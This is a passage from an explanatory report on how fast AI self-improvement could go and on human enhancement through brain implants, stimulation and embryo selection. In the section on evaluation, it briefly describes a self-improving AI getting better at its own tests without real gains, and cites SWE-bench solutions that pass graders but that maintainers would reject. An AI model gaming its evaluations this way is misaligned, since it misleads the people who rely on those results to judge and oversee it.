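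Thorstad also warns against extending an accelerating trend. A 1960 model fitted to world population growth predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. Their tenfold acceleration needs about a 360-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Thorstad's objections are much stronger against growth many orders of magnitude beyond that.

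## How fast could self-improvement go, and what would slow it?

If AI research does start to speed itself up, something will eventually slow it down again. How much progress happens first depends on what that something is. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the most extreme possibility with a simple example. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the work of improving them. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter:

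2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The tenth takes about a day and a half, and the twentieth takes two minutes. In those two minutes, the AI researchers would have to design a new chip, get a factory to make it and install it. Nobody expects this to happen, but the example shows that the time each doubling takes has to keep shrinking for progress to run away completely.

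### Why infinity is so hard to reach

Generation time is the time one turn of the self-improvement loop takes. The philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that most recent models leave it out. Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every small gain immediately helped to produce the next one. In practice, a company has to finish a new model before it can use that model to develop the next.

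If every turn of the self-improvement loop takes the same amount of time, growth can't be singular, meaning that capability can't become infinite within a finite time. Suppose each turn takes six months and squares the system's capability, which starts at 2 on some scale. Capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, then reaches about 4.3 billion after two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but only 20 turns fit into ten years and each one produces a finite number, so capability is finite at every date. Larger gains per turn wouldn't change this.

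Suppose each turn of self-improvement adds just one unit of capability but takes 10% less time than the turn before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many turns take five years in total, and capability passes any given level before then.

Ord's theorem states that growth is singular, meaning that capability reaches infinity in a finite time, if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any limit. Generation times can approach zero and still fail the first condition. If they are six months divided by 1, then by 2, 3, 4 and so on, their total grows without limit and capability never reaches infinity.

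Jones's equation hides this because, in it, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. When the loop runs in separate turns, growth can outpace every exponential as long as the percentage gain per turn keeps rising, but reaching infinity in a finite time also requires turns that take almost no time. Ord therefore considers the ordinary case to be growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, a model that improves by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third would be about 310 times better within a year if the pattern continued. Fitting Jones's equation to those figures could give a date for the singularity, although the pattern doesn't lead to one.

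Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would probably pass through several phases. As AI replaced human researchers, the generation time would fall and growth would speed up. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate. It would then level off as the possible improvements ran out. Self-improvement could still be fast and dangerous under these limits. Even if AI made progress only ten times faster and the pace never rose again, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

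### Waiting for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and extra thinking can only partly replace it. Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function. For AI research, with equal weight on both inputs, it is:

pace = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the computing power available for experiments and L is the amount of research labour. Both equal 1 today, so today's pace is 1 as well. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and if it is negative, a shortage of either limits progress. Suppose ρ is −0.2, computing power stays fixed and the supply of AI labour becomes unlimited. L^ρ then shrinks to zero, which leaves:

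pace = (½)^(1/−0.2) = (½)^(−5) = 32

Progress could never exceed 32 times today's pace, no matter how many researchers there were or how fast they thought. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for a range of values. The middle column below shows what the same formula gives for a thousandfold increase in labour.

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
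|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI used −0.4, a figure from American manufacturing, to argue that a software-only explosion would be short-lived. Progress would peak at less than six times today's pace, then slow as ideas became harder to find.

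Factories may be a poor guide to AI laboratories, so in 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. If computing power and staff can easily replace each other, a company should shift strongly towards whichever becomes cheaper. Whitfill and Wu reported how easily one replaces the other as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). More labour can make up for a lack of computing power when the elasticity is above 1, but not when it is below 1.

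Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted all research computing alike, which would mean no ceiling. They got −0.10 when they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, which become more expensive as the models grow. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the margin of error includes 0, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same records supported opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough. Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the second estimate but didn't put great weight on it. They had guessed much of the data, and they used a single OpenAI figure to work out research computing for every company and year.

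Forethought had already argued against such a bottleneck. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Algorithms also kept improving over the previous decade even though near-frontier experiments became much scarcer, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. And economic data on extra workers are a poor guide to the effect of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best. Forethought concluded that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

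Continued progress over the last decade is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck. But if the most valuable innovations help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a laboratory that relied on small experiments could miss them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Even Forethought gave only a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year.

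Computing power is also needed to run the AI systems that do the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research effort exceed 1 for both capability and efficiency.

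Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both are so uncertain that progress kept accelerating in only 49% of his simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. He leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the chance would be lower than 49% if either were a bottleneck.

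### Can millions of researchers work at once?

Jones's equation assumes that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. With λ at 0.6, a billion times as many researchers would speed progress about 250,000-fold, so a year's progress would take about two minutes. The economist Trammell finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

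Trammell's model therefore includes "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing research into pieces, coordinating the work and combining the results:

effective research effort = the smaller of (researchers available, researchers the tools can use)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory can run 20 million AI researchers but its tools can keep only 100,000 of them usefully busy. Doubling the 20 million achieves nothing until the tools improve. What happens next depends on how quickly they do:

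- If the tools improve at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, they don't hold progress back.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, only later.
- If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't make it keep rising.

Some steps also have to happen in order. In a training run, some calculations need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each run.

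Trammell expects a large, one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together, because copies can share what they know. He also worries that copies think too much alike, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably cause an explosion. His argument mainly weakens forecasts of its timing, because hardly anyone has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed period and recording at what group size extra agents stop helping. Kim and colleagues found that even small teams often waste their budget, but their experiment can't show where the limit lies for thousands of agents with better tools.

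### Training runs that take months

The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In their scenario of accelerating progress, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes only about two weeks, so a laboratory couldn't train a new model from scratch for each doubling unless training runs became much shorter. It could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them, or keep improving the same model after its initial training.

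*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates a laboratory that halves the length of its training runs each time the pace of progress doubles. Each halving uses up one doubling of software efficiency that could have made the laboratory's models more capable. If five doublings of efficiency would otherwise have doubled the pace, it now takes six. Including this adjustment changed the probabilities in the forecast by only a percentage point or two.

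The result depends on whether the runs can keep getting shorter. If the pace rises tenfold, a three-month run has to finish in nine days, and if it rises a hundredfold, in less than a day. Ord expects every kind of loop to reach a minimum length. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of the system, and improvements to it would soon run out if the model inside stayed the same.

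### Knowing whether the next model is better

A laboratory that trained a new model every nine days would also have to evaluate models at that pace. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks it would fail to do so. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated AI that improved itself against a set of tests would get better at the tests but might only appear to approach superintelligence. Reed points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

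*State of play of AI progress*, an earlier Interconnects reply to the AI 2027 scenario, made a similar complaint about published tests. Companies train models to do well on them and pay for new examples that look almost identical, so a steep rise in scores may show only where researchers have focused their effort. It also predicted that AI progress would not obviously accelerate, but METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled now counts against that.

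Tests become even less informative above human level. If people write the questions and know the answers, a system slightly better than all of them gets the same full marks as one that is vastly better. Ord notes a related weakness in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. It could rise to infinity simply because a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, and such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn new skills.

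Other measures keep working however capable the system becomes. A computer can check a proof that no person could have found, a chess program can play against its predecessor, and a clock can time a training run. But nobody can tell whether a new business strategy is better than the best human one without trying it. Reed argues that most jobs also lack the necessary training data. Books describe how to negotiate, for example, but contain few step-by-step records of real negotiations, and customers reveal what they want only when somebody offers them a product. He therefore expects broad superintelligence to require slow and expensive work throughout the economy.

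Reed's argument is more convincing about the range of abilities that would improve than about how fast the loop could start, since AI research itself provides plenty of quick feedback. It supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that algorithms could improve quickly while other abilities lagged. Reed doubts that a laboratory could avoid this lag by inventing a better learning method, since it would have no varied, real problems to test the method on. Byrnes's example of the human brain is evidence against Reed's doubt, because it shows that a learning method can work far beyond the problems that shaped it.

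### How many years of progress could fit into one?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that if AI research were fully automated, there would be about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress. They put the chances of the same progress within four months at about 40% and 10%, respectively.

Their simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900. The amount of hardware stays fixed from then on, and the company never pauses to check what its AI has built. Each run of the simulation draws four numbers from these ranges:

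| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the middle value in every row, the first doubling of software takes about 11 days, compared with three months in the recent past. Progress speeds up slightly at first, but r falls as software approaches its limit, so after nine doublings each one takes longer than the last. The first year includes about 26 doublings, which would take 6.5 years at the recent rate of four a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to hardware, so those 26 doublings equal a little over three years of overall AI progress.

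The immediate speed-up accounts for nearly all of this. If it were 2 instead of 8, the first year would bring only about one year's worth of overall progress. The 8 is a cautious choice from several rough estimates, including a survey of five researchers that implied 10 and a simple economic calculation that gave 15. It also conflicts with the more pessimistic views about experiments, because if ρ were −0.4, even unlimited labour couldn't make progress eight times faster.

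The room for improvement is even harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations, 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in 30 years, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a large improvement. They guess at further gains from better data and learning methods that biology can't use. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

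GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, came three years after GPT-2. They think a similar advance, starting from AI that already matched human researchers, would produce systems well above human level in many fields. By their very rough comparison, the median forecast behind AI 2027 is faster than about four-fifths of their simulations. Compressing 30 years of progress into one would almost certainly take a new paradigm, which the simulation doesn't include. Their estimate therefore doesn't cover the sudden brain-inspired breakthrough that Byrnes predicts.

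### Chips improve more slowly than software

Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Solomonoff's example relied on hardware, so it used one of the slower loops. AI could design better chips for existing factories, but somebody would still have to make and install them. Improving the manufacturing process takes even longer. Ord thinks a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on today's chips, could take decades to develop.

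Even so, the slow hardware loop could restart a fast software loop that had stalled. In the formula for experiments, doubling the computing power doubles the maximum pace, so a ceiling of 32 becomes 64. Davidson and Houlden assume a fixed stock of hardware, which is cautious because companies would probably keep buying chips. A laboratory that had reached its ceiling could still speed up, but only as quickly as new machines arrived.

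## Could brain-computer interfaces make people superintelligent?

People might keep up with advanced AI by connecting it to their own brains. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or does both. So far, these devices mainly help people with paralysis use a computer or speak. But Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, hopes they will eventually let healthy people merge with AI.

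### From a spike to a cursor or a word

When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire, although the command never reaches the muscles. Fine electrodes in the cortex pick up the small changes in voltage. A chip registers a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold, and software counts the spikes at each electrode many times a second. A decoder then turns the counts into cursor movement. In a simple decoder, the cursor's speed to the right is:

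speed = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

Here n is the number of spikes above an electrode's usual count, and w is that electrode's weight. Suppose the first electrode has a weight of 2 and records three extra spikes, while the second has a weight of −1 and records one extra. The cursor moves right at a speed of (2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 5 units. Another set of weights controls movement up and down.

The software finds the weights by having users imagine following a moving target. Once users control the cursor themselves, they can see its errors and correct them. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) reports that Neuralink's participants begin by trying to move a hand, but within minutes think only about where the cursor should go.

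For speech, surgeons place the electrodes in areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. A neural network estimates which sound the user is trying to make, and a language model finds the most likely words. This step can turn a garbled string of sounds into the right sentence, so some of the accuracy comes from patterns in English that the language model has learned.

Other devices involve less damage to the brain but usually give a less detailed signal:

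| Device | What it reads | What it can write | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted arrays (Neuralink, Paradromics) | Spikes from single neurons or small groups | Sensations such as touch, in research | Surgeons open the skull and electrodes enter the cortex |
| Blood-vessel device (Synchron) | Combined activity of many neurons | Nothing in trials so far | A catheter carries it through a vein in the neck |
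| Surface grids | Combined activity under each contact | Broad stimulation of the area below | Surgeons open the skull, but the grid stays on the surface |
| Ultrasound | Changes in blood flow, which lag behind the neurons | Changes in activity, even deep in the brain | Possibly none, though the skull blurs the signal |

Merge Labs, a research company that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, wants to combine ultrasound with molecules that interact with neurons to avoid putting electrodes in brain tissue. It launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, some of it from OpenAI.

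### How fast are the best implants?

Researchers often test cursor control by asking the user to click on one highlighted square in a grid. They score it in bits a second, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice:

bits a second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. On a 900-square grid, someone who makes 61 correct clicks and one wrong click in a minute scores about 9.8 bits a second.

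| Task | Speed | Word errors | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Pandarinath and colleagues, 2017 | 3.7 bits a second for the best user | – | 3 |
| Cursor, Neuralink, 2026 | 8 to 10 bits a second for several users, above 10 for one | – | Several of 21 |
| Speech from implanted arrays, Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 24% | 1 |
| Speech from a surface grid, Metzger and colleagues, 2023 | 78 words a minute | 25% | 1 |
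| Speech from implanted arrays, Card and colleagues, 2025 | 56 words a minute | Below 1% | 1 |

Neuralink published its own figures, while the other results come from academic teams. Card and colleagues measured speed during everyday use at home, but they measured the error rate in tests where the man tried to say words shown on a screen. Metzger's grid was faster partly because its decoder chose from only about 1,000 words, while the two implanted systems chose from 125,000.

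Brain-computer interfaces can transform the life of someone who can't speak or move, but they don't yet give a healthy person an advantage. According to Neuralink, an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits a second. The best users of its implant roughly match that speed. The most accurate speech implant produces words at about a third of the rate of someone comfortably giving a presentation in English.

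### The case for a faster connection

Musk has argued that people and computers have "a bandwidth problem". People can take in a lot through their eyes but have to respond by typing or speaking, while AI systems exchange data far faster. If slow output is what holds people back, an implant that bypasses the fingers and voice could let them work with AI at closer to its own speed.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) questions the assumption that people will express more as their implants record more. An interface may record a vast amount of neural activity, but a decoder can interpret only part of it, and the person may not have meant to communicate that part. Somebody preparing to speak, for example, may briefly activate several words and reject all but one. In 2025, Paradromics reported reading more than 200 bits a second from sheep, but the sheep weren't expressing anything.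 The company had played tones to them and identified the tones from activity in the auditory cortex.

Memory aids offer a better argument for enhancement, because they could change thinking itself. A person can keep only a handful of items in mind at once. People also have to know they need a fact before they can look it up, whereas their own memories often come to mind unprompted and suggest connections. An implant that expanded working memory, or made a library as accessible as personal experience, might let someone understand problems that nobody can grasp today. But to build one, engineers would have to know how the brain stores and combines ideas, which is much harder to work out than which way someone is trying to move a hand.

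Some researchers have also linked brains directly. In BrainNet, an experiment published in 2019, two people watched a Tetris-like game and decided whether to rotate a block. A computer read their decisions through the scalp and sent them as magnetic pulses to a third person, who controlled the block but couldn't see where it had to go. Depending on the decision, the pulses either produced a flash of light or didn't. Five groups of three chose correctly about 81% of the time. Each message carried one bit, as much as a spoken "yes" or "no".

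### Ten bits a second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, think the bottleneck is in the brain and that Musk is wrong to blame the fingers. They estimated how much information people handle each second in a wide range of tasks. A fast typist manages two words a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit:

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

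The fingers might limit typing speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. One competitor set a record by inspecting a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of an implant, which they predict would carry his thoughts at about 10 bits a second.

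By the same calculation, 56 words a minute is under 5 bits a second, about half the fast typist's rate. This rate isn't comparable with Neuralink's cursor score, which is calculated as if every square were equally likely and so isn't reduced for predictability.

The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough estimate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. It lists 13 for listening to English but 39 for speech across 17 languages, because the two calculations allow for predictability differently.

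Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raise a more serious objection. They argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the nervous system (summarised in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Sauerbrei still accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, as Zimmer (2024) reported in The New York Times. An implant might therefore give somebody very fine control of a robotic body without speeding up their reasoning.

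Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, defends high-capacity implants on different grounds in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He argues that a device has to record many neurons in detail to recover a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read a number plate, even though the number itself takes up very little data. Angle has a commercial interest, but the analogy is sound, and Jiang says much the same about noisy brain signals. The argument justifies more electrodes for patients, but it doesn't show that healthy people have a backlog of unexpressed thoughts.

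Jiang leaves open whether they do. Nearly all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so plans or ideas could form faster than anyone has been able to observe. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador is more doubtful. He told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get round the speed limit on conscious thought.

The rate at which people express decisions is also a poor measure of how good the decisions are. A chess player with 35 legal moves conveys about five bits by choosing one, and so does the strongest chess program. The program chooses better because of the computation it does before it moves. People could therefore become smarter without a higher output rate, and raising the rate wouldn't by itself make anyone smarter.

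### Bostrom's objections

In his 2014 book, Bostrom was sceptical about enhancing healthy people with implants. *SRG 4*, the reading group's notes on that part of the book, summarises his reasons, including that the brain already has excellent channels for receiving information. The retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, and a large part of the cortex specialises in interpreting them. That rate is a million times Zheng and Meister's estimate for deliberate behaviour, so sending in more data would do little unless the rest of the brain could use it.

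He also argued that nobody could simply download thoughts from one brain into another, because brains have no standard format for concepts. Xie and Alanwar cite evidence that people understand even ordinary words differently. Among 100 people, researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin".

However, brains have more in common than this objection might suggest. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink trained a model on one participant's brain signals and transferred it to another with 99% of its parameters unchanged, and that it outperformed the second person's existing decoder. Xie and Alanwar describe a study in which speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story, and their brain activity fitted a common map of meanings. A computer might therefore learn to translate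 some signals between brains. But moving a cursor is much simpler than explaining a new theory of physics, and both results involved reading brains, not writing ideas into them.

Practical skills would be especially hard to copy. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose ability depends on hand size, muscle strength and years of correcting errors by ear. The pianist's brain activity wouldn't fit another person's body. Stimulation might help a student learn faster, but the student would still have to practise.

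Bostrom also worried about the risks of surgery. Electrodes can cause infection and bleeding, and he cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency and memory. Neuralink says its device has caused no serious adverse events. But even if none of 21 recipients had one, the true risk could be as high as about 13%, with 95% confidence. A paralysed person might reasonably accept that risk, but few healthy people would.

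His most important objection was that people can get most of the benefits from a screen. Someone with a phone can already search the Internet, store unlimited notes and talk to an AI. An enhancement implant therefore has to be enough better than a phone to justify brain surgery, and stay that way as phones and AI improve.

### Which part would do the thinking?

Suppose a person connected to a powerful AI through a brain implant could outperform every expert in the world. To find out where the ability came from, researchers could test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the AI did just as well without the person, the AI would be the superintelligence, and the implant would only be a way of communicating with it.

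Researchers have already tested how well people work with weaker AI through ordinary screens. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. A more direct connection might reduce misunderstandings, but people would still have to work out when to overrule a more capable AI.

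A person and an AI working together might outperform either alone until the person can add nothing the AI lacks. Partnerships once seemed to have the advantage in chess. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and programs, beating teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than people that a human partner can rarely improve their moves.

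Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme* describes a Neuralink experiment in which a man who has lost his speech thinks the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an AI agent called Grok carries it out on his computer. This is very useful to him, but Grok works out how to do the task, just as it would if he had typed the request.

The human part would also become a bottleneck if it had to approve everything. Chan and colleagues estimated that a leading laboratory could run 20 million AI researchers. If each asked a person one yes-or-no question, and the person answered one a second without sleeping, the answers would take about 230 days. The person could instead let the AI make most decisions and contribute goals and occasional corrections. Angle warns that even a paralysed person who lets AI control a robotic limb gives up some agency.

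A much deeper connection could blur the boundary between the person and the AI. The AI's suggestions might feel like the person's own ideas, and artificial circuits might gradually take over more of the brain's work. The person would care a great deal about whether they were still the same person. But Bostrom pointed out that an implant able to do most of the brain's thinking would already be artificial general intelligence, and its makers could run it on an ordinary computer without surgery. This route therefore depends on AI for most of its power, unless implants can improve the biological brain itself.

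### Has stimulation improved anyone's memory?

The best evidence that implants can improve cognition comes from people with epilepsy whose doctors had already placed electrodes in their brains to locate seizures. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded neurons in the hippocampus and calculated the firing pattern that normally accompanied a correct memory in each patient. They then stimulated the hippocampus with that pattern, and performance on memory tests rose by about 35%. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues used software to predict when any of 25 patients was about to forget a word, and stimulated the temporal cortex at that moment. This raised the number of words they recalled by 15%.

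Poorly targeted stimulation can do harm. When Joshua Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus or a neighbouring area in 49 patients during learning, without timing the stimulation to brain activity, the patients' memory got worse.

These experiments don't show that an implant can improve a healthy person's memory. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the successful systems may have restored part of what the patients had lost. Surgeons don't put electrodes in healthy people's brains for such studies, so there is no controlled evidence that implants improve cognition in healthy people.

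Stimulation through the scalp is safe enough to test on volunteers. In 2019 Robert Reinhart and John Nguyen applied weak alternating currents to 42 people in their sixties and seventies. After 25 minutes, the volunteers did about as well on a working-memory task as people in their twenties, and the benefit lasted at least 50 minutes. A 2023 review of about 100 alternating-current studies found modest to moderate improvements in cognition. But a 2015 review of single sessions of direct-current stimulation, a related technique, found no reliable effect in healthy adults.

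Even a real gain of this size would be far from superintelligence. An improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, for example, would move an average person to about the 62nd percentile. Nobody has shown that such gains add up if stimulation continues for years, or that they carry over from memory tests to scientific work.

### Trials and surgery set the pace

Neuralink's history shows how slowly implants reach people. The US Food and Drug Administration rejected its first application for a human trial in 2022, and the company implanted its first participant in January 2024. It had three participants by the end of that year and 12 by September 2025. Newsmax's *Musk* (2025) reports that Elon Musk promised "high-volume production" and almost fully automated surgery for 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, the new procedure would pass the electrode threads through the brain's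 protective membrane without removing any of it.

The number of participants rose from 21 in late January 2026 to just over 30 in November, an increase of about one a month. Even if the company was manufacturing devices in high volume, it wasn't yet implanting that many.

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved a pivotal trial, the kind of study companies use to seek permission to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) says the trial will test whether people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the neurons controlling muscles, can operate digital devices by thought. Unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) says participants should expect to commit about 24 months, and the FDA may then need 12 to 18 months to review an application to sell the implant.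 If Neuralink waits for participants to finish before applying, it is unlikely to have permission to sell the implant even to this one group of patients before the end of 2029.

Hardware problems can add to the delay. In Neuralink's first participant, some threads pulled back from the brain within weeks, which left fewer working electrodes. The company restored much of his performance by changing the software, and it says later participants have had better signals.

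Neuralink calls its study the first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface in the United States. If so, Neuralink reached this stage before Synchron, which had tested its blood-vessel device in ten people and raised $200 million in November 2025 to prepare for its own pivotal trial. That month, Paradromics got permission for an early trial of its speech implant, starting with two people.

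China has several competing programmes. The Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing had implanted its Beinao-1 surface grid in three patients by March 2025 and planned ten more that year, while the Shanghai company StairMed was testing flexible electrodes that enter the cortex. In 2025 the Chinese government set targets of major technical breakthroughs by 2027 and an internationally competitive industry by 2030.

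All these trials are for people with serious medical conditions. A company that wanted to sell enhancement to healthy people would need evidence that the benefits justified the risks, and nobody has begun to collect that evidence for implants. A clinic in a permissive country could skip some of these steps, but it would still need surgeons, volunteers, and time for the volunteers to recover and learn to use the device.

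The software could change faster than the implants. If millions of people already had high-capacity implants, a company could connect all of them to a more powerful AI overnight. Outsiders would have had years to watch the number of implants grow, but the timing of the final jump in intelligence would depend on progress in AI.

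## Could biology raise human intelligence far enough?

Genetic technology could make the brain itself more capable, whereas a brain implant would get most of its power from AI. According to *SRG 4*, Bostrom thought genetic technology might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Most of the methods that might achieve this work on embryos, so the results would take decades.

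### Drugs and training

IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 15. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined trials of stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved test performance by 0.21 standard deviations, equivalent to about 3 IQ points, and modafinil improved it by 0.12, or about 2 points. Amphetamine had no reliable effect.

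Practising memory tasks makes people better at those tasks, but Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found no convincing evidence in 2016 that it raises general intelligence. School does more, and Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year adds 1 to 5 IQ points. A commenter in *SRG 4* estimated that treating iodine deficiency adds 3 to 4 points on average. These gains are valuable, especially for people who would otherwise go without schooling or iodine, but nobody has shown that they can take someone beyond the existing human range.

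### Choosing an embryo

Embryo selection uses the natural genetic differences between siblings. It has four steps:

1. Doctors collect a woman's eggs and fertilise them in a laboratory.
2. After five to seven days, a technician removes a few cells from the outer layer of each embryo. The laboratory reads their DNA, often using the parents' genomes to fill in gaps, as the 2024 review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes.
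3. Software calculates a polygenic score for each embryo, a prediction of a trait obtained by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants.
4. The parents choose an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the womb.

The score is a simple sum:

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and b is the variant's estimated effect. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. Suppose three variants change IQ by 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 points per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points. A real score may include millions of variants.

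Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, worked out how much parents could gain. They assumed that the genetic values of siblings vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. This fits a world in which genes account for half of the variation in IQ, and half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings: 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is then:

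gain = i × 7.5 × √a

The number i is how many standard deviations the best member of a group is expected to be above the group's average, and a is the share of the genetic variance that the score captures.

| Embryos | i | Gain with a perfect score | Gain if the score captures a fifth of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 19 points | 8 points |

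Going from ten embryos to 100 adds less than the first ten did, and few couples get even ten healthy embryos. Some embryos also fail to develop after transfer. *PEStimate* (2026), a model of selection against disease, found that earlier work had overestimated the benefits by ignoring these failures. If half of all transfers fail, ten embryos give about the same benefit as five that are certain to survive.

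### What companies claim and what others find

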